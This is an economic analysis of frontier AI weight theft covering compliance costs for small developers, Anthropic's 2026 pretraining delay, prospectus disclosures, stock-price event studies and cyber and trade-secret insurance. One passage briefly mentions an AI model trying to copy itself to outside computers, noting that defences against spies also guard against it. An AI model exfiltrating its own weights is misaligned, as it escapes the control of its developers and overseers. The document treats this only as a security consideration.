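Spending on training frontier models rises as the market grows, like advertising in Sutton's theory, and spending on security could too. More valuable weights attract more capable thieves, and a bank may demand better protection from its supplier as it comes to depend on AI. A fixed legal minimum for security would instead burden small developers heavily at first and less as their sales grew. At present, though, training costs so much more than security that the cost of training probably does far more to limit the number of frontier developers.

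### How small companies have responded to similar rules

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence of how a new compliance burden affects competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They found that one week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

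Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps in Google's store left the market, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but some of the apps that were never released would have become popular.

In both cases the burden fell on thousands of small businesses, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of those are rich. The websites' behaviour may be more relevant than their suppliers' costs. Websites had reason to drop small suppliers because they shared the legal risk, and a hospital held responsible for its AI supplier's security might likewise choose a large, familiar developer.

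Introducing the top level of the American defence certification would cost a small contractor with sales of $20 million about 13% of a year's revenue, and a larger one with sales of $5 billion about 0.4%. It is too early to say how many suppliers will leave the defence market, because the defence department began putting the certification into contracts only in November 2025. The number of small businesses with defence contracts had already fallen by 43% between 2011 and 2020, according to the Government Accountability Office, so a further fall would not prove that the certification caused it. Many small suppliers have responded by renting a compliant workspace from a specialist and handling sensitive files only there.

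### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has provided the best evidence of what a frontier developer will give up to protect its weights. In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft. The company warned that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

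*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of an essay by Dario Amodei dated 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. The delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

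*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Some reports treated several separate decisions as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain it. Amodei also mentioned two kinds of delay that were unrelated to theft. Anthropic had delayed releasing some finished models while it improved its filters against misuse, and had delayed the full internal use of another.

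The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the security of its weights, and six weeks is more than a month. Anthropic could have decided in October to postpone a run planned for November. But the prospectus gave no date and did not identify the model, so it could refer to an earlier delay. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether the two are the same.

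It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to theft. The prospectus mentions only the protection of weights and other intellectual property, while the essay adds alignment and doesn't say how the time was divided. If security and alignment work were done at the same time, the slower one set the length of the delay. For example, if security needed five weeks and alignment needed six, security added nothing to the delay, although it would have caused a five-week delay by itself. Some of the security work may also have been aimed at threats other than human thieves. Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against spies overlap heavily with defences against an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

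### What six weeks are worth

The financial cost of the delay seems modest. If Anthropic moved 150 people who each cost it $1 million a year, their pay comes to $150 million a year, which the company was already spending. But it loses the work they would have done on new models.

The lost time probably costs more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in nearly $8 billion in six weeks, but it keeps selling its existing models during the delay. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay costs just under $0.8 billion in sales. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks refining models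 it had already pretrained.

In the worked model, a six-week delay shortens an AI model's competitive life by six weeks if rivals' release dates don't change. At $0.5 billion a month, that costs about $0.69 billion. Even if the new defences made theft impossible, the delay would be worthwhile only if p × s would otherwise be above about 0.15. If a thief would take 80% of the later profit, the chance of a successful theft would have to be above about 19%. If a thief would take 10%, the delay would lose money even if theft were otherwise certain. If the same defences also protected the next two models, the threshold for p × s would fall to about 0.05.

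Anthropic's decision is therefore consistent with a serious fear of losing business to thieves. But the company may instead have estimated a lower cost of waiting than this, or acted mainly because a stolen or misaligned model could hurt people who are not its customers. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

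A rival that skips the security work gains six weeks. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead. The gain is immediate and certain, while the theft the rival risks may never happen. The gain would be smaller if the rival had delays of its own, and another commenter on StanislavKrym's post claimed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn.

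The rival also exposes Anthropic to some of the risk. If the rival's model is almost as good as Anthropic's, a thief who steals it can sell the copy to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would then have paid for the delay and still face a competitor with stolen weights.

### A barrier to entry or a shared benefit

People who distrust the large developers can read their enthusiasm for security as an attempt to keep competitors out. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic could meet such a rule more easily than a start-up. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the Task Force's draft, which fits Jake Gold's prediction that the leading companies would help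 write the rules. The staff may have been involved simply because they know the most about the problem.

Anthropic's delay is some evidence against this reading. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have waited for a law that bound them too. A rule based on capability also would not apply to most small developers until they had a frontier model, and by then they would probably have investors who could pay for security.

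IAPS and IFP, by contrast, argue that developers left to themselves spend too little on security. Suppose better security costs a developer $1 billion and makes theft 20 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the developer $3 billion, the improvement is worth $600 million to it, less than the improvement costs. If the theft would also cost other developers $4 billion, because the stolen model would compete with theirs too, the improvement is worth $1.4 billion to the industry. Counting the harm to the public from misuse would raise its value further. Competition makes the shortfall worse because, as IFP argues, a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't.

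The same rule can both prevent theft and reduce competition. In the example with five developers and a $100 billion market, requiring $1 billion of security spending could prevent thefts that no single company had enough reason to prevent, but it would also drive one of the five out. The remaining four might gain more from losing a competitor than from the lower risk of theft, so their support for such a rule is weak evidence of how much theft they expect.

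### Cheaper security for small developers

Sharing a facility is the obvious way to reduce the disadvantage. If ten developers equally split the $1 billion annual cost of protecting a data centre, each pays $100 million, or 5% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 billion. RAND notes that organisations already get basic protection by using modern cloud services. According to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a draft NIST guideline would divide responsibility for security among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, and covers the operator's duties in the most detail.

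IFP wants the government to own the most secure facilities and have private partners help run them, much as companies and universities run America's national laboratories. It suggests starting with small sites that can run models but not pretrain them. Such sites would suit a small developer that needed to protect a finished model quickly. The government would pay the fixed cost, but it would also have to decide which companies could use the facilities.

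Renting has drawbacks. The landlord may be a competitor, as several of Anthropic's suppliers are. A building that holds ten developers' models is also a better target than one that holds a single model, and one serious mistake by the operator could expose all ten.

A small developer can also choose to buy only measures that delay theft, since its model will soon be out of date. Because frontier weights are large files, one such measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of answers a second, which is enough for many small companies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others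 thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

Developers that publish their weights don't have to pay to protect them from theft, because anyone can already download them. This gives companies with little money for security one more reason to publish their weights, if they can earn a return in some other way.

None of these options does much to protect methods. A developer can rent a shielded room for its weights, but protecting its methods depends on whom it hires and what it tells them, and it has to make those decisions itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal methods and propose a separate set of five security levels.

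## Investors: how security risk shows up in disclosures and prices

A developer that sells shares to the public must both defend against theft and tell investors about the threat. Anthropic disclosed the threat in its October 2026 prospectus, where about 94 of roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Share prices are another source of evidence about security risk.

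### What Anthropic told investors

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that outsiders had tried to copy, distill, extract or reverse-engineer its models, sometimes by sending them systematic requests, and might keep trying. It warned that such copying could make its products less distinctive and help competitors sell similar ones for less. It also described its model weights as a valuable target for state-sponsored spies.

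Anthropic wrote about attempted distillation as something that had already happened, in a document that mostly describes what might happen. Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, counted 1,419 uses of "may" and 666 of "could", then looked for sentences that open with "For example, in" and a date, since those describe real events. There are 14, several about the same event. Van Ess lists a Chinese state-sponsored group's misuse of Claude Code for hacking, a service outage, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. None of these is a theft of weights. This fits the lack of any confirmed theft in the public record, though Anthropic can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

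Investors can also learn from changes between drafts of a filing. In its 9 October draft, Anthropic wrote that it might receive a formal demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission. In the public version, it wrote that it had received one. It would be important news if a later filing changed in a similar way, from describing model weights as a target to reporting that someone had taken them.

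Other developers' filings add little. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June, a week after Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus covers xAI, but PitchBook values xAI at about $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion. A theft that destroyed a tenth of xAI's value would reduce the combined company's value by 2%, so SpaceX's shareholders have less reason than Anthropic's to care about such a theft.

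EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports from the company's filing that customers who broke its rules supplied between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion it took in over the first nine months of 2026. Distillers are only some of these customers, and Anthropic did not give a separate figure for them. It warned that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. Distillation therefore appears first in the company's accounts as revenue, which the company would lose by stopping it. An investor who cared only about the next quarter might prefer a developer that left distillers alone.

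### Why the warnings reveal little about the size of the risk

Every company going public has to list risks (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). The usual examples are competition, market demand and staff development (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, calls such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate". Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material omission from a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Leaving out a risk that later comes true could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, while including it takes only a paragraph. Its lawyers would therefore probably have mentioned theft whether they thought the expected loss was $100 million or $100 billion.

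The law gives companies more reason to distinguish security problems that have happened from those that might. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for warning that security problems might occur when it had already discovered one. The past tense in Anthropic's passage on distillation is therefore better evidence than the passage's length or alarming tone.

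### How an event study works

Investors lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their trades may reveal more than a company's warnings. An event study compares how a share moved when some news came out with how it would normally have moved that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily gain and β measures how strongly it tends to move with the market. Economists estimate both from the months before the news. Suppose α is close to zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day a company announces a theft, its shares should fall by about 1.2%. If they fall by 4% instead, the abnormal return is about −2.8%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of about $2.8 billion. Economists usually add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it.

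The method works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened at the same time. American Superconductor would be a poor subject, because most of the fall in its share price came before it announced the theft.

Even a clean event study understates the cost of a theft that investors partly expected. If they assigned probability p to a theft costing D, the company's market value already reflected an expected loss of p × D, and news of the theft removes only the remaining (1 − p) × D. For example, if a theft would cost $20 billion and investors had put its chance at one in four, the news cuts the company's value by $15 billion, because the value was already $5 billion lower. An event study of the theft doesn't directly measure that expected loss, which is what affects investment.

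### What happened to shares after thefts and attacks

Chris Carr and Larry Gorman's *The Revictimization of Companies by the Stock Market Who Report Trade Secret Theft Under the Economic Espionage Act* (2001) is the study closest to the subject. They examined listed companies whose trade secrets were stolen in thefts that led to federal charges, and found that the companies' shares fell significantly when the news came out. The sample was small because prosecutors had brought only a few dozen cases since the law passed in 1996, and some victims had no listed shares.

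The sample was also unusual because prosecutors have generally caught a suspect by the time they file charges, and may have recovered the secret before a competitor could use it. The drop could therefore be smaller than it would be after a successful theft. It could also reflect investors' discovery that the company had weak security, or their dislike of a long court case, more than the value of the secret.

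*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues, examined attacks on listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. Companies lost roughly 1% of their value over three days when hackers took customers' personal financial information, but there was no significant fall after other attacks. A 2018 working paper by the same economists also found some evidence that victims invested less in the short run, along with lower sales growth at large companies and retailers.

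The second result is weak evidence that shareholders would react little to a theft of model weights, even though weights contain no customers' bank details. Most of the attacks became public because American law requires companies to tell people whose personal data they have lost. No such law makes a company tell the public about a stolen design, so the sample probably contains few thefts of valuable technology.

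Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they hid but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a hidden one was discovered. Managers seem to hide the worst attacks, so studies that rely on voluntary announcements would underestimate the damage.

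### A lost sum or a higher cost of capital

News of a theft can lower a share price because investors expect less profit. It can also make them demand a higher return on their money because the profit looks riskier. That required return is the company's cost of capital, and raising it affects every later project.

In *Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), Chris Florackis and colleagues estimated each listed American company's exposure to cyberattacks by how closely its disclosures about cyber risk matched what hacked companies had written. Shares in the most exposed companies earned up to 8.3% a year more than those of other companies, but did badly when concern about cyberattacks was high. Economists expect this pattern if investors want higher returns for bearing the risk. The measure also predicted later attacks, so comparing thousands of these disclosures yields some information, even if one company's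 warning reveals little.

The 8.3% figure is the largest of several estimates, and it covers every kind of cyber risk. The data run from 2007 to 2018, when technology companies did unusually well. Florackis and colleagues adjusted for other known influences on returns, but exposed companies may still have grown faster than investors expected.

Small changes in the cost of capital have large effects on a company valued mainly for distant profits. When Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, PitchBook calculated that this price required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, assuming that shareholders wanted a 12% annual return and that cash flow then grew by 3% a year. At those rates, a dollar of yearly cash flow is worth $11.11 (1 ÷ 0.09). If shareholders wanted 13%, it would be worth $10, and they would also discount it more for the wait until 2030. Together, these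 would reduce Anthropic's value by about 13%, or about $125 billion. A theft that cut the value by 1%, the average loss after an attack on customers' financial data, would cost less than $10 billion.

A single past loss reduces later training mainly by leaving the developer short of cash, as happened to American Superconductor. Anthropic could be vulnerable in this way. By November it had promised $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their use fairly quickly, but some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put it in default on others.

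A higher cost of capital lowers the return on the next project, but its effect on training is modest. In the earlier worked model with b at 0.5, suppose the income from a run arrives a year after the spending, on average. Raising the cost of capital from 12% to 13% then shrinks the most profitable run by less than 2%. Even the full 8.3 points would shrink it by about 13%, whereas a theft risk (p × s) of 0.4 shrinks it by about half when the theft happens at the end of month 3. A data centre that earns steady income for ten years loses more value. One extra point lowers the present value of its income by about 4%, and 8.3 points lower it by more than a quarter. If fear of theft raised developers' cost of capital, it would therefore discourage them from owning data centres more than from training models. This would work against the advantage of owning complementary assets.

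The risk of theft may not raise a developer's cost of capital. A shareholder who owns a hundred companies loses little from one theft, and so needs no extra return for bearing that risk. Investors should demand a higher return only if thefts tend to hurt many of their companies at once. That might happen if somebody published a frontier model's weights, since the free copy would compete with every other developer's models. But many companies that buy AI would gain from lower prices, which would partly offset the losses of investors who own shares in both groups.

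### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at less than $6 million. This raised the possibility that a follower could get close to the frontier very cheaply, so investors' reaction is a rough test of how they price cheap imitation.

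| Company | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity for data centres | −28% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | AI chips and networking | −17% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | −14% |
| Alphabet | Gemini; cloud computing | −4% |
| Microsoft | Stake in OpenAI; cloud computing | −2% |
| Meta | Open-weight models | +2% |
| Apple | Mostly a user of AI | +3% |

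Suppliers' share prices fell by a much larger percentage than those of companies that own frontier models. If investors had feared only that imitators would take the developers' customers, they would have had little reason to sell Nvidia shares, because imitators need chips too. The fall in Nvidia's price therefore suggests that investors expected low-cost imitation to make developers spend less on training. Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices only weakly reflect what frontier developers lost, though, because both companies earn most of their money from other businesses.

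The forecast soon looked wrong. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, while Meta kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion. When OpenAI raised $40 billion that spring, investors valued it at $300 billion, up from $157 billion the previous October. Nvidia regained about 90% of the loss within a month. Its shares fell again during a market-wide slump over tariffs, but had made up the whole loss by June. The company was worth about $5 trillion in early November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

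The fall may instead have reflected efficiency gains, since better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model even if nobody copies anything. Investors were probably not reacting to theft, because OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had distilled its models became widely known only after the shares had dropped. That complaint should have reassured Nvidia's shareholders a little, because a company that learns by distillation needs somebody else to keep paying for frontier models.

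The timing also makes the fall hard to interpret. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, and R1 was a week old. The main news that weekend was that DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Many investors may have been slow to notice the earlier releases, or may have sold because others were selling. Nvidia's shares rose by almost 9% the next day. The later recovery is also hard to interpret, because demand for inference grew enormously and could have hidden a real loss from imitation.

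### Share prices in 2026

Most of the year's news about model copying came out before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, so their price can't show how investors reacted to it. Anthropic first reported distillation in February, the security agencies issued their advisory in September, and Anthropic described its new defences in October. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and expected trading to begin on 19 November.

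Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a few clues from before then. Mowshowitz estimated that they marked Anthropic down by about 4% on its disappointing third-quarter revenue, which had no obvious connection to copying. Miller (2026), in *Investor Insights on AI Security and Anthropic's IPO Challenges*, reported that the odds of an Anthropic share sale dipped on one market, Polymarket, after the American government in April accused Chinese companies of copying. This is weak evidence, because the bet was on whether Anthropic would sell shares and the dip may have had another cause.

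Anthropic closed its first day of trading 17% above the offer price, which valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares dropped below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by 4 December, four days after Amodei announced a six-week training delay in an essay. Shareholders evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but the essay's effect on the price can't be isolated because the shares were so volatile and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay to protect weights.

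Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 5% a day for reasons specific to the company. Over a three-day window, the normal variation is about 8.7% (5% times the square root of 3), so a fall has to reach about 17%, or about $300 billion at a value of $1.75 trillion, before it clearly stands out. An event study could therefore detect a ruinous theft but would miss one that cost $50 billion. Kamiya and colleagues could detect a loss of 1% only by averaging over many attacks, and frontier developers have not suffered enough known thefts to do the same.

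Alphabet and Amazon are even less suitable subjects than SpaceX, because a loss at one AI developer is tiny compared with the rest of their business. Among the accused copiers, MiniMax and Z.ai might be better subjects, because both have listed shares and earn much of their revenue from AI models. If their shareholders thought distillation was vital, both companies should have lost value when Anthropic blocked distillers in the autumn. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would have to allow for fear of American sanctions, which could push the shares down even if distillation were commercially useless.

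### Why analysts pay little attention to theft

PitchBook's June analysis scored AI developers on capital efficiency, quality of revenue, independence in computing, governance and the durability of their competitive advantage, but not on security against theft. PitchBook did consider an unlikely disaster whose cost it could calculate, estimating that an emergency move away from SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

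PitchBook's view of competitive advantage explains why theft might not matter much. It thought that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, leaving a quarter to a half of it after a year, but that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade like this. It gave Anthropic nine out of ten for durability because companies had built Claude Code into their software development and compliance procedures. PitchBook argued that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek could narrow the gap on benchmarks without replacing that integration or the support that keeps large customers. A stolen model would not replace the integration or support either.

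PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. This is limited evidence of loyalty, because spending on AI was rising everywhere and part of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it. Customers on Vercel's service switched easily when Fable 5 disappeared. Even loyal customers can use a rival's low price to negotiate a discount, and PitchBook's figures show that a rival with copied models could do great damage this way.

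PitchBook put Anthropic's computing costs at 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which leaves a gross margin of 44%. If competition forced Anthropic to cut prices by 14% while costs stayed the same, the margin would fall to about 35%. PitchBook's pessimistic case, in which the margin is below that level, values the company at $180 billion to $290 billion, at least 70% less than the $965 billion it was then worth. Much of the drop comes from the case's assumption of slower revenue growth. Still, a lasting price cut would hurt shareholders much more than losing some customers for the few months in which a stolen model stays competitive.

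Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to new model pricing and contractual discounts between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Competition from OpenAI's Astra may explain much of the loss, and nobody has worked out whether Chinese models trained on Claude's answers contributed.

### Has anyone isolated a price for weight theft?

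Nobody seems to have estimated how much theft investors expect. Anthropic's share price alone doesn't show this, because it also reflects their views on everything else that affects the company's value. A value of $1.75 trillion is consistent with investors expecting no theft and valuing all of the company's future profit at that amount. It is equally consistent with them expecting thieves to take 40% of that profit permanently, in which case a perfectly secure Anthropic would be worth about $2.9 trillion.

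A confirmed theft at a listed developer would provide the first direct measurement of how investors price theft. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a listed company has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general grants a delay on national security or public safety grounds. Banking groups asked the commission in 2025 to scrap the rule. If the rule remains, Anthropic would probably have to announce a serious theft of its weights, and the fall in its share price would show how much worse the news was than investors had expected. If other developers' shares also fell that day, investors would be worrying about competition from the stolen model or about everyone's defences. If those shares rose, investors would be expecting the victim's customers to move to its rivals.

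## Insurers: what they cover, exclude and charge for

An insurer that covered stolen weights would have to price that risk separately, whereas a share price combines it with other risks. In an online forum, one reader asked whether the threat of theft explained why nobody was training billion-dollar models. Another expected companies to buy fairly affordable insurance against theft, and pointed out that film studios and software companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to copy.

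How affordable the insurance would be depends on how likely theft is. In the earlier example of a $2 billion training run, a thief who takes the weights at month 3 and wins 80% of the later profit costs the developer $3.6 billion. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*), so a premium is roughly twice the expected claims. If the chance of theft is 1%, full cover would cost about $72 million, which a frontier developer could easily pay. If the chance is 50%, the premium would be $3.6 billion, the same as the payout, and nobody would buy the policy.

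Even affordable insurance does not remove the expected loss from theft, because policyholders on average pay more in premiums than they get back. Insurance is therefore worth buying mainly when an uninsured loss would do further damage. American Superconductor, which seems to have cut research because it was running out of cash, would have benefited from a large payout in 2011. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a $3.6 billion loss without a payout, so it has much less to gain from insurance than a small developer does.

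### What a cyber policy pays for

The standard American cyber policy has eight parts, each with its own limit, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021). Four cover the policyholder's own losses and four cover claims by others. Coverage depends on when the policyholder discovers an incident, because it may not notice for months or years. One insurer, Zurich, covers the cost of responding to a breach, the cost of replacing digital assets, and income lost while business is interrupted.

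After a theft of weights, a policy like this might pay for investigators, lawyers, and sales lost while the developer took its systems offline. It probably would not pay for the loss of customers who switched to the stolen model. In a guide to its data recovery cover, Beazley excludes "the value of lost data that is not restored". An unofficial copy of an insurer's *Policy Wording and Guidance* more explicitly excludes "profits, royalties, or lost market share related to data" and names trade secrets as an example.

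Leader's Edge's *Protecting Trade Secrets*, an account by a company that sells trade secret insurance, explains that cyber policies treat a secret as a digital asset but pay only to recreate the data. This doesn't help a developer whose weights are stolen, because it still has its own copy. JD Supra notes that general liability insurance would probably pay for a computer destroyed in a fire but is unlikely to pay for a lost trade secret.

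An insurer may pay more readily when the secret belongs to someone other than the policyholder. *Trade Secret Disclosure Qualifies as a "Privacy Event" Under Professional Liability Policy* describes a Delaware case from August 2025 in which a company sought cover for its settlement with a customer that had accused it of misusing confidential information. A cloud company that let a thief copy a developer's weights might therefore be insured against the developer's claim, while the developer had no insurance for its own lost profit.

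Some insurers appear to cover stolen models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It classifies six products as covering model extraction, in which an attacker copies or reconstructs a model. But it relies on insurers' public statements and counts a threat as covered if the marketing material names it, so a policy that pays only for the investigation could count as coverage.

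### Why insurers leave out lost profit

The first difficulty is working out the size of the loss, which depends on how many customers the thief can serve and how soon the developer would have replaced the model anyway. An insurer can avoid disputes over this by agreeing a value in advance, but a model's value falls quickly. If the two sides agreed on $2 billion at launch, the payout a year later could be many times what the model was then worth, and the developer would gain from a theft. The agreed value would therefore have to fall every month.

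Theft of model weights is harder to prove than theft of a truck, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. A competitor with a suspiciously similar model may have distilled the developer's model or done its own research rather than stolen the weights.

The developer also controls much of the risk. It decides who can open the weight file and how much to spend on guarding it, and the insurer can't easily check. Insurance would weaken the developer's motive to take care, as Arrow pointed out. Developers with poor security would also be the keenest to buy it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes this kind of hidden information as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI.

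There are also very few frontier developers. Fire insurers can predict their claims because they cover many thousands of buildings. Suppose an insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 2% chance of theft a year. Expected claims are $200 million a year, but a single theft would cost the insurer ten times that. It would need a lot of spare capital and would charge extra for holding it.

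### Attacks backed by a state

Insurers also limit what they pay when a government is behind an attack. Many trace the problem of insuring such attacks to NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the CIA and later Britain blamed Russia, and Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled that Merck was entitled to read this as meaning traditional warfare, and the insurers eventually settled.

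Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so insurers had good reason to write clearer ones. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, announced new rules for cyber policies. From 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy sold there had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

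The minimum exclusion only has to cover war, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. Some insurers exclude more. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the clauses in use at Lloyd's into seven types, and the strictest excludes every state-backed attack, in war or peace. Lloyd's has since banned clauses that don't meet its rules.

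A foreign agency that quietly copied a model would not stop a country from functioning, so a policy with the minimum exclusion might still pay for the investigation. An insurer could argue that losing the country's best AI model impaired its security, but nobody has tested the phrase in court. Under the strictest clause, the developer would get nothing. Outside Lloyd's, many policies still use wording from before the Second World War, or close to it, so a developer could try the argument Merck won.

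For the exclusion to apply, the insurer usually has to prove that a state was responsible. A developer that publicly blamed government hackers for taking its weights, perhaps to win help from Washington, would give its insurer a reason to refuse the claim. The exclusion does the most commercial damage when a state passes the weights to one of the developer's competitors.

### Cover for trade secrets

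A few insurers cover the value of a stolen trade secret. Business Insurance's *Insurtech links with Chaucer on trade secrets coverage* (2023) reports the launch of Crown Jewel Protector, which covers industrial espionage and leaks by insiders up to the "pre-agreed fair market value" of the secret. Its sellers expected to offer $25 million of cover. Three more insurers and reinsurers joined later that year, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023).

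When a policyholder suspects a theft, the insurer assigns a lawyer, who can bring in investigators and ask a court for a restraining order. If they fail to recover the secret, the insurer pays the agreed value and then sues the thief. If it recovers more than it paid out, the policyholder may receive some of the excess. This arrangement suits a theft by a former employee who has assets worth suing for. The Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks are for cyber insurance and might not apply to a trade secret policy, but an insurer would be unlikely to recover its money from a foreign intelligence agency.

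The $25 million limit available in 2023 is only 1.25% of the cost of a $2 billion training run and about 5% of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. Other intellectual property insurance is even less relevant, because most of it covers companies accused of infringing someone else's rights. The sellers of Crown Jewel Protector estimate that 90% of such policies do this. In Cozen O'Connor's *Trade Secret Litigation Fuels Demand for New Generation of Insurance Products* (2026), the lawyer James Gale says cover for a company's own stolen secrets is "much harder to obtain" and still expensive. Gale thinks even $500,000 or $1 million of insurance can help a company accused of theft, because it pays for the early stages of a defence.

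Insurers could provide much more cover for a risk they understood. Trout found that the largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, provide cover in the low billions of dollars. A company with several such policies might have up to $20 billion of cover. The industry could therefore fully cover the $3.6 billion theft, but not the whole value of a leading developer. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, which is less than Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

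### How insurers have treated AI developers

In 2025 and 2026 insurers became more cautious about AI, mainly because they feared claims from people harmed by it. More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. In January 2026 a body that drafts standard policies introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick. Some insurers want these exclusions only as an option. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

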